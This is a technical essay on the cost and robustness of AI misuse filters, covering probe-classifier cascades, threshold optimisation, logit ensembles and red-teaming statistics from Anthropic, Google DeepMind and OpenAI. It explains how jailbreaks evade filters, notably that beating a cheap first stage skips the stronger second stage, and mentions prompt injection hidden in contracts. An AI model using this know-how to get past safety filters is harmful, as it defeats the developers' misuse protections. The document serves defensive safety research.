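A first stage that uses a lot of compute can also limit how much a developer saves by escalating less. In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage accounted for 77% of the total compute. Halving the 10% escalation rate would have reduced the total by only 12%, while replacing the first stage with a probe reduced it by a factor of about eight.

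### What a cascade can detect

In the simplest cascade, the system treats anything the first stage doesn't escalate as harmless, and the second stage has the last word on the rest. The cascade then catches an attack only if both stages flag it. If the first stage escalates a share $d_1$ of attacks and the second stage would flag a share $d_2$ on its own, the cascade's detection rate $d$ satisfies

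$$d_1 + d_2 - 1 \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(d_1, d_2).$$

If the first stage escalates $d_1 = 98\%$ of attacks and the second stage alone would catch $d_2 = 95\%$ of all attacks, the cascade catches between 93% and 95%. It catches 95% if the second stage would also have missed every attack that the first stage fails to escalate, and 93% if the two stages never miss the same attack.

Adding a first stage at these thresholds can only lower detection. Yet some cascades in the 2025 study scored slightly higher than the full-size classifier alone. The score compares filters at equal false positive rates, and the first stage also lowers the false positive rate, so the developer can lower the second stage's threshold to flag more inputs.

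Suppose the second stage alone catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 94% at 0.2% if its threshold is lowered. If the first stage escalates 99% of attacks but only half of the harmless prompts that the second stage would wrongly flag at the lower threshold, a cascade using that threshold catches at least 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The gain depends on how often the two stages make the same mistakes. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless traffic and its errors are unrelated to those of the second stage, it clears 95% of the second stage's false positives. A second stage that would flag 2% of harmless traffic on its own would then flag only 0.1% as part of the cascade. If the first stage escalates every harmless prompt that the second stage wrongly flags, there is no gain. Cunningham and colleagues think their cascades benefited because the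 two stages made partly unrelated errors.

Anthropic's researchers didn't use this opportunity to catch more attacks in their later two-stage cascade. They set the second stage's threshold as if that stage worked alone, and chose a threshold for the first stage at which it escalated the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

A cascade can also do worse than its first stage alone. If the first stage escalates 1% of harmless prompts, the cascade can't flag more than that 1%, however low the second stage's threshold is. The study's score averages detection over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Above 1%, which is most of that range, the cascade can't catch any more attacks, while the first stage alone would catch more as its threshold fell.

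The second stage can be useful even if it only removes false positives. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) studies a related task, finding instructions hidden in contracts to manipulate a language model reviewing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those Haiku flagged. The check cut the false positive rate to zero without losing any of the attacks Haiku caught, at less than a sixth of the cost of running Opus on every contract. The cascade still caught only 90% of attacks, because Opus never saw the ones Haiku missed.

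Replacing the Opus check with a threshold on Haiku's confidence saved only 0.02 cents per contract, left a false positive rate of 0.53%, and lowered detection to 84.4%. The 0.53% could be a single false positive in a sample of about 190 contracts, so the test may be too small to show whether the cascade's true false positive rate is below 0.1%.

None of the attacks in these results were designed to beat the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets a prompt past the weak first stage also evades the strong second stage, which never checks it. If an attack strategy raises the first stage's miss rate from 2% to 30%, the cascade catches at most 70% of those attacks, even with a perfect second stage. A cascade that matches a full-size classifier on saved attacks could therefore be much weaker than that classifier against people who can test it repeatedly.

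### Letting the probe decide clear cases

The 2025 study suggested two improvements to the simple cascade. The first stage could sort prompts into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and escalate only the unsure ones. The final score could also include the first stage's score. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of the three-way design with a probe and a prompted Gemini model. Their cascade has two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, on the probe's score $s$:

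$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le t_0,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1,\\ \text{attack} & \text{if } s \ge t_1.\end{cases}$$

The upper threshold saves little compute in live use, because few prompts score that high. Its main effect is on detection, which is now

$$d = P(s \ge t_1) + P(t_0 < s < t_1 \text{ and the language model flags the prompt}),$$

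with both probabilities taken over attacks. The cascade can thus catch attacks that the language model would miss. In return, any harmless prompt that scores above $t_1$ is a false positive that the language model can't correct.

This design suits the Gemini models because they have no threshold that a developer could lower once the probe has removed some false positives. A simple cascade therefore could not have a lower miss rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The probe and Flash also had different weaknesses. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks built from publicly known methods, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

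A cascade of this probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Escalating more prompts to Flash beyond the best operating point raised the error again, because Flash then misclassified prompts that the probe had classified correctly.

Most of this improvement must come from choosing the right prompts to escalate. To estimate the uncertainty of the cascade's error, Kramár and colleagues approximate it as

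$$(1-f)\,E_{\text{probe}} + f\,E_{\text{LLM}},$$

where $f$ is here the share of all test prompts that go to the language model. This would be the error if the system chose those prompts at random. With the published errors of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, and with $f = 8\%$, it gives 2.59%. For the cascade to beat Flash, escalation has to remove at least 0.6 points of the probe's error, or almost a quarter of it, by rechecking 8% of the prompts. So the probe's mistakes must be concentrated among the prompts that it finds uncertain. The approximation ignores this concentration, so the published error bars for the cascade are only rough.

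The paper gives the cascade's escalation rate as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The two figures might refer to different groups of prompts, but the paper doesn't say so, and neither is necessarily the rate on harmless traffic. More than a third of the test prompts are attacks, so if the 8% covers all test prompts, the rate on harmless ones could be anywhere from zero to about 13%.

Kramár and colleagues also state that the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the plot they cite shows the weighted error, which a cascade could lower by flagging fewer ordinary prompts while missing just as many attacks. The error bars in the plot also overlap, so the large cost saving is better established than the improvement over Flash.

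### Finding the best pairs of thresholds

The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the probe's usual decision point. Kramár and colleagues first describe a simpler method that escalates everything within a fixed distance of that point, but it can waste calls on the side where the probe is more reliable. Trying every pair of thresholds would be slow, because more than 50,000 test prompts give over a billion pairs. The researchers use a faster algorithm and credit its core ideas to Gemini 3.0 Pro Deep Think and other language models, whose suggestions they checked and edited extensively.

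The algorithm starts with the language model deciding every prompt and then hands prompts over to the probe, beginning at the two ends of the probe's ranking. For each prompt $i$, in order of the probe's score, it needs three losses: $\ell_-^{(i)}$ if the system calls the prompt harmless, $\ell_+^{(i)}$ if it calls the prompt an attack, and $\ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}$ if it uses the language model's verdict. Two curves then give the error added by letting the probe decide $k$ prompts at one end:

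$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\ell_-^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\big), \qquad R(k) = \sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N}\big(\ell_+^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\big).$$

$L$ covers the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts, which the probe classifies as harmless, and $R$ covers the $k$ highest-scoring ones, which it classifies as attacks. Each prompt handed to the probe avoids one call to the language model. A curve falls wherever the probe is right and the language model is wrong.

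An invented example shows the remaining steps. The table lists eight prompts in order of the probe's score, and every mistake counts as one error.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | harmless | harmless | harmless | attack | harmless | attack | attack | attack |
| Language model's verdict | harmless | attack | harmless | attack | harmless | attack | attack | attack |

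The language model makes one error, on prompt 2. When the probe takes over from the low end, $L$ is 0 after one prompt, −1 after two and three, and 0 after four and five. When the probe takes over from the high end, $R$ stays at 0 for three prompts and rises to 1 at the fourth.

The next step replaces each curve with its lower convex hull, which the system can reach by choosing at random between two thresholds. The hull of $L$ goes directly from the third prompt to the fifth. Handing over prompt 4 adds an error, but also handing over prompt 5 saves another call with no extra error, so stopping between them would be wasteful.

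The algorithm then takes the straight segments of both hulls and sorts them by slope, the error added per call saved. This works because a choice at one end of the ranking doesn't affect the error at the other end. In the example, the sorted segments are:

- Prompts 1 and 2 at the low end, which remove half an error per call saved.
- Prompt 3 at the low end and prompts 6 to 8 at the high end, which add no error.
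- Prompts 4 and 5 at the low end, which add half an error per call saved.

Joined in this order, the segments form the frontier. The system makes one error with eight calls and none with six. Two calls, one each for prompts 4 and 5, also give no errors, while no calls give one. The cascade does better than either classifier alone in this example because the probe corrects the language model's error on prompt 2, and the language model correctly classifies the two prompts that the probe ranks in the wrong order.

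Sorting the prompts takes the most time, about $N \log N$ steps for $N$ prompts, and the remaining steps take time proportional to $N$.

The end of the frontier is less reliable than the paper's description suggests. The algorithm treats the two curves as independent and cuts off the result once it has saved $N$ calls. If the cut falls in the middle of a segment, the far end of that segment would require the probe to label some prompts as both harmless and an attack, so the curve can end below the lowest error that the probe can achieve alone. This affects only cascades that make very few calls, because corners before the cut are real pairs of thresholds.

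The algorithm also treats every call as using the same amount of compute, although DeepMind's test prompts range from a few words to about a million tokens. A developer who wants to minimise compute could measure the horizontal distance in tokens or price instead of calls. The algorithm would then hand over the prompts that save the most compute per unit of added error, and the rest of the method would stay the same.

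### Choosing which cases to escalate

Both of DeepMind's thresholds depend on labeled test data. McKenzie and colleagues, who built a cascade to detect high-stakes conversations, used a rule that needs no labels. They ranked all conversations by the probe's score and escalated a fixed share around the median. Because probes are often badly calibrated, the researchers considered the median a better guide to uncertainty than a probability of one half.

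When a classifier outperformed the probe on its own, the cascade typically matched that classifier's AUROC with a third to a half of the compute. For instance, escalating 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched the AUROC of running that model on every case. But no cascade beat the best classifier, a prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

The median rule worked partly because exactly half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, which put the median score close to the point where the two classes meet. On a service where one request in 100,000 is harmful, the median request is clearly harmless, and the harmful ones have some of the highest scores. A misuse filter that escalated requests with scores near the median would use its compute on harmless requests and miss most attacks. It would have to escalate requests with high scores instead, as Anthropic's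 cascades do.

A developer can also train a separate model, called a router, to decide which cases to escalate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeRoute* that escalating an uncertain case helps only if the larger classifier gets it right. They tested two open-weight classifiers from Meta, Llama-Guard-3-1B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, on the public test set WildGuardMix. Alone, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.71. A hypothetical router that escalated only the cases the small model got wrong and the large one got right would have reached 0.81 while using the large model on only 5.09% of cases.

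That score is much higher than the large model's own, so the large model must also get many cases wrong that the small one gets right. Escalating every case to the large model would add those errors back. But the imaginary router needs the correct labels, so its score is an upper limit on what a real router could achieve with these two classifiers.

The real router is a small neural network that reads the small classifier's activations for the last token. Its training examples are labeled 1 if the small classifier is wrong and the large one is right, and 0 otherwise. Examples labeled 1 are rare, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example to get more of them.

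They compared the router with a rule that escalates a case when the entropy of the small classifier's verdict is above 0.5 bits. This means the classifier's probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%, so the rule is a two-threshold cascade like DeepMind's. In identifying the cases worth escalating, the router had an average F1 of 0.50 over six test sets, against 0.35 for the entropy rule. The entropy rule did better on one of the six, a set of moderation examples from OpenAI (0.42 against 0.35).

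The comparison depends on how much each method escalates. One alternative tested was temperature scaling, which divides all the small classifier's logits by the same constant to make its probabilities more accurate. This lowered the entropy rule's F1 from 0.35 to 0.17, but it left the order of the cases from most to least uncertain unchanged. The drop therefore shows only that 0.5 bits was a worse threshold after scaling. Some of the router's advantage over the entropy rule could also come from the choice of threshold. Comparing the methods at equal escalation rates would separate this effect from differences in how well they choose which cases to escalate.

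A router is also harder to maintain than a threshold on the first stage's score. Its training labels depend on which mistakes each of the two classifiers makes, so replacing either one can make the router out of date.

### Averaging the scores of two classifiers

The 2025 study's other suggestion was to include the first stage's score in the final decision. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues do this with a weighted average of two classifiers' logits:

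$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2.$$

Averaging the two classifiers' scores can catch attacks that a simple cascade would miss. If the probe gives an attack a logit of 6 and the second classifier gives it −2, a cascade in which the second classifier makes the final decision lets the attack through. The equally weighted average is 2, which may be high enough to flag it. Averaging can also clear harmless text that one classifier would have flagged, if the other confidently scores it as harmless.

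How much averaging helps depends on how similar the classifiers' errors are. Suppose that each one separates attacks from harmless text by $d'$ standard deviations, and that within each group their scores have a correlation of $\rho$. If the scores are normally distributed, the average separates the groups by

$$d'_{\text{avg}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

Two classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1% would together miss 3.9% if the correlation is 0.9, but 0.9% if it is 0.5. A weaker second classifier can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its mistakes differ enough from the first's.

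Anthropic's results fit this explanation. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of their probe, the Haiku 4.5 classifier and the smaller standalone classifier, all at the same false positive rate on WildChat. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks and did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two standalone classifiers takes more compute but brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's did.

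Those correlations cover only jailbreak attempts. The gain at a fixed false positive rate also depends on whether the classifiers give high scores to the same harmless conversations. If they do, averaging doesn't lower those scores, and the developer can't lower the threshold. The combined filter detects misuse better, which suggests that the errors differ enough overall, but the paper doesn't report the correlation on harmless text.

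The ensembles also had an advantage in the test, because the researchers chose the value of $\alpha$ for each pair that let through the fewest attacks on the test set itself. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives one of the single classifiers, so an ensemble tuned this way can never look worse than its better member. This tuning could explain some of the modest gain from combining the two standalone classifiers. The result for the probe and the Haiku classifier is more reliable, because averaging their logits with equal weights, which requires no tuning, did almost as well as using the best weights.

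McKenzie and colleagues found similar gains outside Anthropic, in the cascade that escalates cases around the median. For escalated conversations, they averaged the scores of the probe and the language model, which worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Even a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, which performed worse alone than the probe did, improved the results when combined with it. This suggests that the weaker model correctly classified some cases that the probe got wrong.

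Running the probe and a standalone classifier on all traffic takes about as much compute as running the classifier alone. To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues turned the ensemble into a cascade. The probe scores the exchange throughout the reply, and the Haiku classifier runs only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The system then averages the two logits. Otherwise, it uses the probe's score alone.

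On the fixed set of red-team exchanges, this cascade let through fewer attacks than running the Haiku classifier on every exchange, and it used a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic's production system has the same design, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, but it saves less compute on live traffic.

The ensemble improves only the decisions on exchanges that the probe escalates. On the test set, the probe misses few attacks on its own, and it should miss even fewer at the lower threshold used for escalation. But an attacker who finds a way to keep the probe's score low would avoid the Haiku classifier altogether.

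## Cost and robustness of deployed filters under attack

Saved attacks were aimed at other filters, so to learn how well a filter resists attacks aimed at it, a developer has to invite people to try to beat it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports such tests for four filters that Anthropic built in succession, along with each filter's compute use and the share of live queries it refused. With these results, readers can compare compute use and robustness without relying on a fixed set of attacks.

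### From separate classifiers to an exchange classifier

The oldest of the four systems follows the 2025 design. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 scored prompts, and a smaller model scored replies. In further tests, red-teamers found attacks that got past both, because one classifier checked only prompts and the other only replies, and each could look harmless by itself.

These attacks also made the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, if the attack also makes the answers worse. But the researchers saw the gap between the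 two results as a bad sign, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the guarded model writes it, each time with the prompt as context. In Anthropic's second system, a single exchange classifier based on Haiku 3.5 replaced both old classifiers. Compute use rose by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now read the replies instead of a smaller one. The researchers could have kept the old reply classifier as an extra layer of defence, but they chose the simpler design.

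The third system is the two-stage cascade. A small exchange classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a larger classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The fourth system, the production system, used a probe for screening instead of the small classifier.

### The four systems on three measures

The table shows the published results, with compute relative to the first system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

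| System | Guarded model in the tests | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

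The cascade has lower figures than the first two systems in all three columns, so it dominates both. Without the cascade, the exchange classifier would be on the frontier, because only the cascade refuses fewer queries. The production system uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute and has a lower vulnerability rate, but it refused 14 more queries in every 100,000. Neither of these two systems dominates the other, so together they form the frontier.

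Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the best trade-off of the four, but that judgement depends on how much refusals matter. On a service with 10 million queries, the production system would refuse about 1,400 more than the cascade, and a developer would have to decide whether the saved compute is worth the extra refusals.

The comparison of refusals is also rough, because the figures come from different models and periods. Those for the earlier systems cover the first week after each one went live, while those for the production system cover a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic. People may use Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 for different work, and even a small difference in how often they ask about chemistry could account for 14 refusals in 100,000. On the same traffic, the production system might refuse no more than the cascade, in which case it would dominate all the others.

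Anthropic's announcement uses a more flattering comparison, an 87% drop in refusals from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is the rise in refusals that came with the 2025 chemical-weapons filter, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filter flagged, including any harmful ones. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about 32%.

### How much the vulnerability counts can show

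The vulnerability rates look precise, but they rest on 21 findings in total. If findings arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For $k$ findings in $n$ thousand queries, the exact 95% interval for the true rate per thousand is

$$\left[\frac{\chi^2_{0.025}(2k)}{2n},\; \frac{\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)}{2n}\right],$$

where $\chi^2_q(d)$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. The table applies this formula to the published counts.

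| System | Findings | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

A true rate of 0.015 lies inside all four intervals. If the four systems were equally robust, counts at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in four.

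The evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade is especially thin. If both had the same true rate, there would be a slightly better than even chance that the six findings favoured the production system at least this strongly. If the published rates of 0.00505 and 0.00878 were exactly right, Anthropic would need almost 8 million red-team queries on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the 5% significance level, but it collected 1.7 million across all four systems.

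The case for reading whole exchanges is somewhat better. The paper reports 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the separate classifiers, although its counts give 2.1. Because one of the two had only two findings, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 19. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. If reading whole exchanges made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The systems were grouped after the results were known, which weakens the statistics, but there is good reason to expect an improvement because the new design fixes a weakness that red-teamers had already exploited.

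The intervals are probably too narrow because the findings aren't independent. A skilled participant who finds one way past a filter may submit several variants of it, while another participant may never find one.

### Differences between the red-teaming programmes

The four rates would be hard to compare even with more findings, because Anthropic changed the test along with the filter. Before red-teaming the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practice on, along with the grading rubrics. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, compared with as little as $25,000 in other campaigns, and paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail.

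These changes could have moved the rate in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues found that practice questions make participants more effective. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to submit an attack that worked on six of the eight, even though it still counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The new questions may also have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced.

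The guarded model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much for the first comparison, between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, because the 2025 results suggested that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That may be less true of the production system, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations, so replacing the model also changes the filter.

The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for something else. But a stricter filter pushes more people above 5%, which adds queries to the denominator and lowers the measured rate. The rule might also exclude the harmless experiments of a careful attacker who seldom triggers the filter.

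The time participants spent is also hard to interpret. The only high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest minimum time of the four systems. A minimum tends to fall as the number of findings grows, so the production system has an advantage on this measure because it has only one finding. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system, the quickest of 13 findings would take 2.3 hours on average and the quickest of five would take six. By mean time, the production system does slightly worse than the cascade, whose five findings took 33 hours on average.

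### Universal jailbreaks

The paper's main claim about robustness is that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. For this claim, the researchers count an attack as universal only if it answers all eight questions with at least half the detail. Their usual definition requires answers to only most of the questions, and by that definition all 21 high-risk vulnerabilities are universal jailbreaks, including the one in the production system.

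By the stricter standard, participants found four universal jailbreaks in the separate classifiers, after 27 hours each on average, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none in the cascade or the production system. But the production system received far fewer queries than the separate classifiers. At the rate of four in 695,000, one would expect 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding none is

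$$e^{-4 \times 198/695} \approx 0.32.$$

A system no better than the oldest one would therefore have shown no failures in the production system's test about a third of the time.

For the cascade, the same calculation gives a chance of about 4%, so its clean record in the bounty programme is stronger evidence. Expert red-teamers outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks in the cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade had withstood almost three times as many bounty queries as the production system, so the production system's record is weak evidence of its robustness.

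The bounty programme also differs from a real attack. Participants had free access to the guarded model and knew roughly how graders would judge their answers, advantages that real attackers lack. But a well-funded group could spend far more than 1,736 hours and would have no reason to report what it found.

### Cost and refusals in a shadow deployment

Anthropic measured the production system's compute cost and refusal rate in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filter scored live Sonnet 4.5 traffic and recorded its decisions but didn't act on them. Shadow deployment lets a developer measure false positives and escalation on real queries without disrupting users. It is much less useful for measuring detection, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contains, and attackers can't adapt to a filter that never blocks them.

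During that month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If both figures count the same unit, fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused more than a hundred times as much traffic as the whole system flagged.

Most of the compute saved relative to the cascade came from replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe. The classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's 27.8 points of compute, so replacing it saved about 21.4 points. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10% saved only 2.9 points.

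The 5.5% escalation rate also explains why the compute saving over running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on everything was about 18-fold on live traffic, compared with 100-fold on the fixed test data. At the 1% rate implied by the test, the production system would have used 0.6% as much compute as the oldest system instead of 3.5%, so more than four-fifths of its compute goes to escalations beyond that 1%.

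The paper doesn't explain the higher rate. Live traffic may score higher on the probe than the harmless text in the test did. A developer could also choose a lower threshold on purpose, to catch new attacks that raise the probe's score less than the saved attacks did. That extra protection would use about 0.8% of the guarded model's compute, if "roughly 1%" is the right figure for the system's overhead on Opus 4.

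Anthropic's announcement gives the 1% overhead for Opus 4 traffic, but the refusal rate comes from a deployment on Sonnet 4.5. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, a 1% overhead implies that running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would take about 18% as much compute as Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 takes less compute to run, so the same filter would add a larger percentage. If the classifier used a third as much compute as Sonnet 4.5, the production system would add 1.8%. The overhead on Opus 4 is small in any case, but its exact size is less certain than the savings between systems.

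### Attackers who adapt

Fixed test sets contain attacks chosen before the filter existed or without knowing how it would respond. A real attacker tries attacks against the filter and keeps those that work. The attacker needs only one to get through, whereas a test set measures the average miss rate over all its attacks. If 50 attacks each had an independent 1.4% chance of getting past a filter (about the miss rate of Anthropic's all-layer probe on saved attacks), the chance that at least one would succeed is about 51%.

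A fixed set of attack prompts also favours systems it wasn't designed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test of the model's own refusals, without filters. Attacker models had written the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI therefore expects lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To make the test fairer to attackers, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that it hadn't used to create training data for Astra.

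The ranking of filters on a published cost-detection frontier can depend on the attacks used to test them, as Google DeepMind's results show. On short cyberattack requests written plainly, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58%. On rewritten requests, which they call adaptive red teaming, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%. These rates are consistent with a set of 431 attacks, of which the probe would have missed 183 and Flash 89, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

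Testing on the plain attacks alone would not have revealed the 22-point gap on the rewritten attacks. On the plain attacks, the probe detects as much as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The gap also has little effect on the weighted error, which determines each filter's place on DeepMind's frontier. The rewritten attacks are one of five attack sets and carry 1/57 of the total weight, so the gap changes the error by only 0.4 points.

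A probe that differs from the selected one only in how it combines token scores did better, missing 22.97% of the rewritten attacks. It came close to Flash's miss rate with almost no additional compute. But it also flagged almost twice as many harmless security questions, so the improvement may come partly from a stricter threshold.

Although these attacks are called adaptive, the final versions never responded to the probe. In an early version of the set, an attacker model refined each attempt using feedback on whether it had worked. Kramár and colleagues found this not significantly better than a single rewrite and switched to the simpler method. People who could test the probe repeatedly might do better. The researchers state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who consider doing so extremely difficult,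 if not impossible.

An increase in misses under attack does the most damage in the first stage of a cascade, because the second stage never receives the attacks that the first stage misses. The 42% miss rate somewhat overstates this risk because it applies to the threshold the probe uses when it decides alone. A first stage would use a lower threshold for escalation, so it would escalate some of those attacks. How many depends on how far below the original threshold the rewritten attacks scored, which can't be determined from the miss rate.

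Anthropic's red-teaming gives more direct evidence, which is fairly reassuring. The vulnerability rate was almost identical after the cascade replaced the exchange classifier, which had scored everything with a larger model. If the cascade's small first stage had been easy to get past, the rate should have risen. However, the second stage had also moved to a newer base model, and its gains could have hidden losses in the first stage. The uncertainty interval for the cascade's rate also allows a true rate more than twice the one measured for the exchange classifier.

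Cunningham and colleagues don't report which stage failed in the six high-risk attacks on the cascade and the production system. If the first stage never escalated those exchanges, Anthropic could improve the filter by lowering the escalation threshold, which takes more compute. If the second stage examined them and let them through, a lower threshold wouldn't help, and Anthropic would need better training data or a stronger classifier.

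They advise developers to keep testing filters with people. They found that a team relying only on synthetic test cases can fit its filter to those cases, although automated tests let the team try many versions quickly. The prompts that got past Fable 5's cyber filter within days of its launch suggest that red-teaming before a release will also miss some attacks.

### Tiered filters at OpenAI and Google

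OpenAI also uses filters in stages, but its first stage checks the topic of the content, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), small, fast classifiers first determine whether content belongs to a sensitive domain, such as biology or self-harm. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed written policy. The small classifiers are tuned for high recall, so they miss little of the content in their domain, though they may send Safety Reasoner a lot of harmless text.

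Screening by topic may be harder for adaptive attackers to evade, because they have to hide the subject altogether to get past the first stage. Making a dangerous biology question sound innocent isn't enough. The disadvantage is that the second stage must check every harmless question about the subject, which could be a large share of traffic on a service used by many biologists. Each of these checks also takes more compute, because the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's document doesn't compare the two approaches under attack, so the advantage is only inferred from the design.

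OpenAI's approach can use a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If that total consists of the guarded model and the safety reasoning, 16% of it equals 19% of the guarded model's compute ($0.16/0.84 = 0.19$). This is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first practical filter and far above the roughly 1% for its latest filter. But 16% is the highest share in a range, and Safety Reasoner covers more than weapons. It also checks images and videos while OpenAI's models generate them.

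The share of compute spent on checking also changes over a product's life. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice. To limit delays, it sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict but the system can still intervene. An overhead figure from launch week could therefore be much higher than the long-run overhead, and the same would be true of any filter that a developer deliberately sets too strict at first.

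OpenAI has disclosed less about how much compute its newest safeguards use. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a monitor that covers all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure for the monitor or for the misuse filters. The monitor checks for harmful actions by the model itself, so its compute use would not show how much the filters use.

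The jailbreak tests in Astra's system card are also of limited use for judging the filters, because OpenAI ran them on the model without its production safeguards. However, one test uses a measure that would suit filters well. Attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and OpenAI reports how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. Plotting this rate against $n$ shows how protection declines as an attacker keeps trying. A miss rate on saved attacks or a count of vulnerabilities per thousand queries doesn't show this directly.

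Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their findings informed the use of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. However, their figures for compute use and errors come from test sets, so they can't be compared with the escalation and refusal rates from Anthropic's shadow deployment. They also studied only filters on prompts, including multi-turn prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe would catch harm that becomes visible only in the reply.

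These companies use filters alongside other defences. For biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI combines refusals, blocks and account bans, on the theory that an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their own work and that one answer slipping past one layer matters less. Bans can make a filter with a modest detection rate more effective. If a filter catches 90% of an attacker's requests and the developer closes each account after three flags, the attacker gets an average of one answer for every three accounts. The real benefit would be smaller, because attackers can open new accounts and some requests may escape the filter every time. But red-teamers who can send hundreds of thousands of queries without losing access face a weaker defence than attackers would on a service that bans accounts.
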